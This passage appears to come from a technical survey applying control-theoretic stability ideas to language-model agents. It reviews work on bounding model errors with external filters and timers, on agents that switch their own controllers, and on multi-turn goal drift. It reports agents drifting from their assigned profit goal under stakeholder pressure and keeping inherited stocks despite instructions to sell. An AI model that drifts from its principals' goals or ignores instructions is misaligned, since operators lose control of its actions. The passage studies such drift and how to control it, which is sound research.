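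Language models usually sample their replies at random, so a proof could require the Lyapunov function V to decrease only on average. A verifier would still have to bound that average for every transcript, including those containing text written by an attacker. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) reports that exact neural-network verifiers do not scale to models of this size.

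Stability is easier to prove for a simplified model of the agents than for the agents themselves. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) does this for groups of generative models and acknowledges that its equations differ from real models. The equations pull each state variable towards zero, but a real generative model would be destroyed if its state reached zero. The paper therefore interprets the pull as weight decay or as a return to a validated reference point. The equations omit the gradient of the task loss, and the simulations use these equations instead of a trained network. Applying the proof to real models would require showing that they behave as the equations describe.

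### Treating the agent's error as a disturbance

A physical machine supervised by an agent already has a state, a measure of distance between states and often an equilibrium. Du and Chan describe a language model that adjusts targets, limits or controller settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller acts many times a second. They write the model's output as the ideal setting plus an error δ. If the controller's action changes by at most L times the change in its settings, the error changes the action by at most L‖δ‖. Input-to-state stability then bounds the machine's state in terms of the size of δ.

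In the one-neuron loop, for example, a language model could add an offset to the action, where the ideal offset is zero. If the offset never exceeds 0.3 in magnitude, every state that starts within 3.49 of zero ends within about 0.40 of it, as before. But if a misplaced decimal point turns 0.3 into 3, and the offset stays in force until the next call, a state that starts at zero reaches 5.6 after two steps. From there it grows without bound, even if the next call removes the offset.

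The designer has to supply the bound on δ. Du and Chan call their argument a "design template, not a theorem" and say no general bound of this kind exists yet. A model can be confident when it is wrong, so its output probabilities do not measure its error rate. Du and Chan consider conformal prediction the most direct route to a bound. It uses past cases to calibrate how often a planner's set of candidate answers contains a correct one, and the planner can ask for help when it is uncertain. The guarantee is statistical and usually requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

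A bound that holds with high probability on each call can still fail over a long period. If the error on each call has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the bound, and the agent makes one call a minute, the chance of exceeding the bound at least once in a day is 76%.

A filter can instead enforce the bound by clipping any offset beyond ±0.3. The proof then holds whatever the language model outputs, and would hold even if a random-number generator supplied the offsets. It shows that the model cannot destabilise the loop, but not whether the model improves anything.

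Du and Chan also treat slow replies as delays, failed calls as lost data packets and the limited set of possible outputs as rounding. Control engineers have methods for all three. The guarantees in the survey are strongest for language models that only help with the design, for instance by writing controller code that engineers verify before use, and weakest for models that choose the machine's movements directly.

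### Agents that change their own controller

An agent may change more than a few settings while a system runs. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define five levels according to what it can change.

| Level | What the agent can change | Resulting system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nothing | fixed rule |
| 2 | controller parameters and memory | rule that varies with time |
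| 3 | which tool or strategy is in use | switching among rules |
| 4 | how the components are connected | continuous motion with jumps in structure |
| 5 | goals and the design itself | the same, with changing objectives |

Adaptation at level 2 resembles the adaptive laws of the previous section. The higher levels add switching, and both switching and adaptation use up part of the same stability margin. Suppose V decays at rate γ while everything else is frozen. Adaptation at a speed of up to ρ can reduce that rate by Lρ, and a total delay of τ can reduce it by βτ. Each switch can multiply V by ν. With one switch every T seconds on average, the switches add growth at the rate (ln ν)/T, so V still decays overall if

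γ > Lρ + βτ + (ln ν)/T.

The full condition has similar terms for changes to the workflow and the goals. With γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2, switches must be at least 1.30 seconds apart on average when there is no adaptation or delay. If adaptation and delay reduce the margin by 0.195, the minimum rises to 1.90 seconds. Faster adaptation or slower replies therefore require less frequent switching.

The theorem that combines all the mechanisms needs a correction. It requires the Lyapunov function V to exceed a fixed multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including the parameters, and to decay at rate γ while the parameters are frozen. If the frozen parameters are not zero, V cannot meet both conditions, because the decay would take it below its lower bound. The argument works if V measures only the plant and the memory.

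The simulations use a linear plant with two state variables that switches between two controllers, not a language model. In one run the margin is 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the state converges. In the other, with faster adaptation, more frequent switching and a longer delay, the margin is −4.662, and the state diverges. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the margin is a reliable early indicator of instability. Two runs are little evidence for that, and a system with a negative margin can still be stable.

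The printed equations weaken the test further. The adapting parameter appears in neither the plant's equation nor the switching rule, so adaptation cannot affect the state. The value 0.609 also leaves out the plant's delayed feedback term. With that term included and the delay set to zero, displacements under the second controller can decay at a rate as low as 0.10 per second. A V comparable to the squared distance then decays at no more than 0.20 per second, so the positive margin does not prove that the simulated system is stable.

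Eslami and Yu propose two thresholds to keep switches apart in time. The agent changes controller when a score rises above h and changes back only when it falls below −h. If the score changes at a rate of at most M, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. A score written by a language model can jump from one reply to the next, and then no finite M exists and the guarantee no longer holds. A timer outside the model could enforce the same minimum time between switches without any assumption about the score. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants in their conditions may be hard to verify for language models.

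### Drift that levels off

The third use of these ideas concerns conversations, where there may be no physical plant. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a language model drifts from goal-consistent behaviour over many turns. At each turn they compared its probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the same conversation. The measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

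In one experiment, Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2-7B had to rewrite a passage over eight turns. The text had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a length limit, while new instructions called for a more conversational style. In the other experiment, the models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Some runs included reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over all turns of the customer conversations.

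| Model | Divergence | With reminders | Rating | With reminders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The divergence fluctuated within a limited range instead of growing steadily. Dongre and colleagues describe this with a recurrence in which drift settles at an equilibrium. A simple example is

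D(k+1) = 0.8D(k) + 0.1.

Starting from zero, D rises to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and approaches 0.5. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth at each turn, so |D − 0.5| is a Lyapunov function for the recurrence. Drift eventually stops growing, but the model remains off its goal permanently. If a single reminder resets D to zero, D climbs back to 0.45 in ten turns. A reminder that removes 0.05 at every turn lowers the equilibrium to 0.25.

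To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in D from one turn to the next. They interpret a negative slope b as a force that pulls the model back. But independent random numbers also give a slope of about −1, because a value above the average is usually followed by a lower one, and the line explains about half of the variation. For the 70-billion-parameter model without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. The data are evidence against steady growth over eight turns, but they do not show a restoring force.

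A negative slope b is also not enough for stability. Each turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + b, so b must lie between −2 and 0. For the 8-billion-parameter model with reminders, b was −2.44, so the fitted recurrence overshoots its equilibrium of 17.6 by 44% more each turn and never settles. For the larger model, reminders raised the fitted equilibrium from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues describe the shift as consistently downward.

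Even a good fit would describe only the sampled conversations. Proving that the recurrence holds for all inputs would require a bound on the next D after every possible message. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) gives a reason to expect exceptions. In three controlled environments, agents failed abruptly once they had to track too many interdependent facts, and the critical point differed between models. A smooth recurrence fitted to easier tasks would not predict these failures.

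### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent starts from a context that has already drifted. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to cut emissions. When the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share held in stocks that do not serve the assigned goal. The score always lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 would be trivial.

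In the first test, each agent traded for 30 steps under this pressure. In the second, it continued for 10 steps from the end of a 30-step run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted. The experiments used ten random seeds. "Thinking" versions of a model write out their reasoning before they act.

| Model | Under direct pressure | After taking over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | drifted | not applicable |
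| Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | almost no drift | drift generally increased |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking versions | almost no drift | usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 | almost no drift | consistently returned to the goal |

In a harder version, the instructions required 32 steps of cutting emissions before a switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini completed that phase and ten more steps before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, even though the instructions told them to sell. Part of the measured drift came from this failure to sell.

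GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions stated explicitly that existing investments were part of the budget. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from an agent under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest the simpler task may explain the difference. They tested models available by early 2026, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

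### Testing the analogy

The two drift studies measured different quantities in different models, so neither refutes the other. But a recurrence with a single equilibrium near zero cannot describe Qwen3-235B in the trading experiment, because its drift increased after the takeover. A recurrence with two stable levels can:

D(k+1) = D(k) + D(k)(1 − D(k))(D(k) − 0.4).

D returns to 0 from any start between 0 and 0.4, and rises to 1 from any start between 0.4 and 1. A steady push of 0.02 per step moves the lower stable level only from 0 to about 0.06, so the agent would appear robust in a test that starts at 0, but an agent that inherits a D of 0.5 keeps drifting toward 1.

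The vocabulary of stability is useful here because it suggests two tests. Researchers could vary the drift in the inherited transcript and look for a threshold. They could also check whether the drift score is a state by comparing different transcripts with the same score. If these lead to different average paths, the recurrence leaves out something that matters. Wang reports a difference of this kind between types of injected content. Preferences persisted over ten turns in the models tested for this, while some models corrected injected facts.

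This vocabulary can make a fitted curve look like a guarantee. The proof that scores below 0.4 form a region of attraction applies only to the recurrence until someone shows that the score predicts the agent's next step and bounds the prediction error for every permitted input. Baheri and Wei come closer to avoiding this problem, because they test their choice of state on logs and enforce the list of permitted actions outside the model. Their result limits the risk of specified harms over a fixed number of steps and does not require the agent to be stable.
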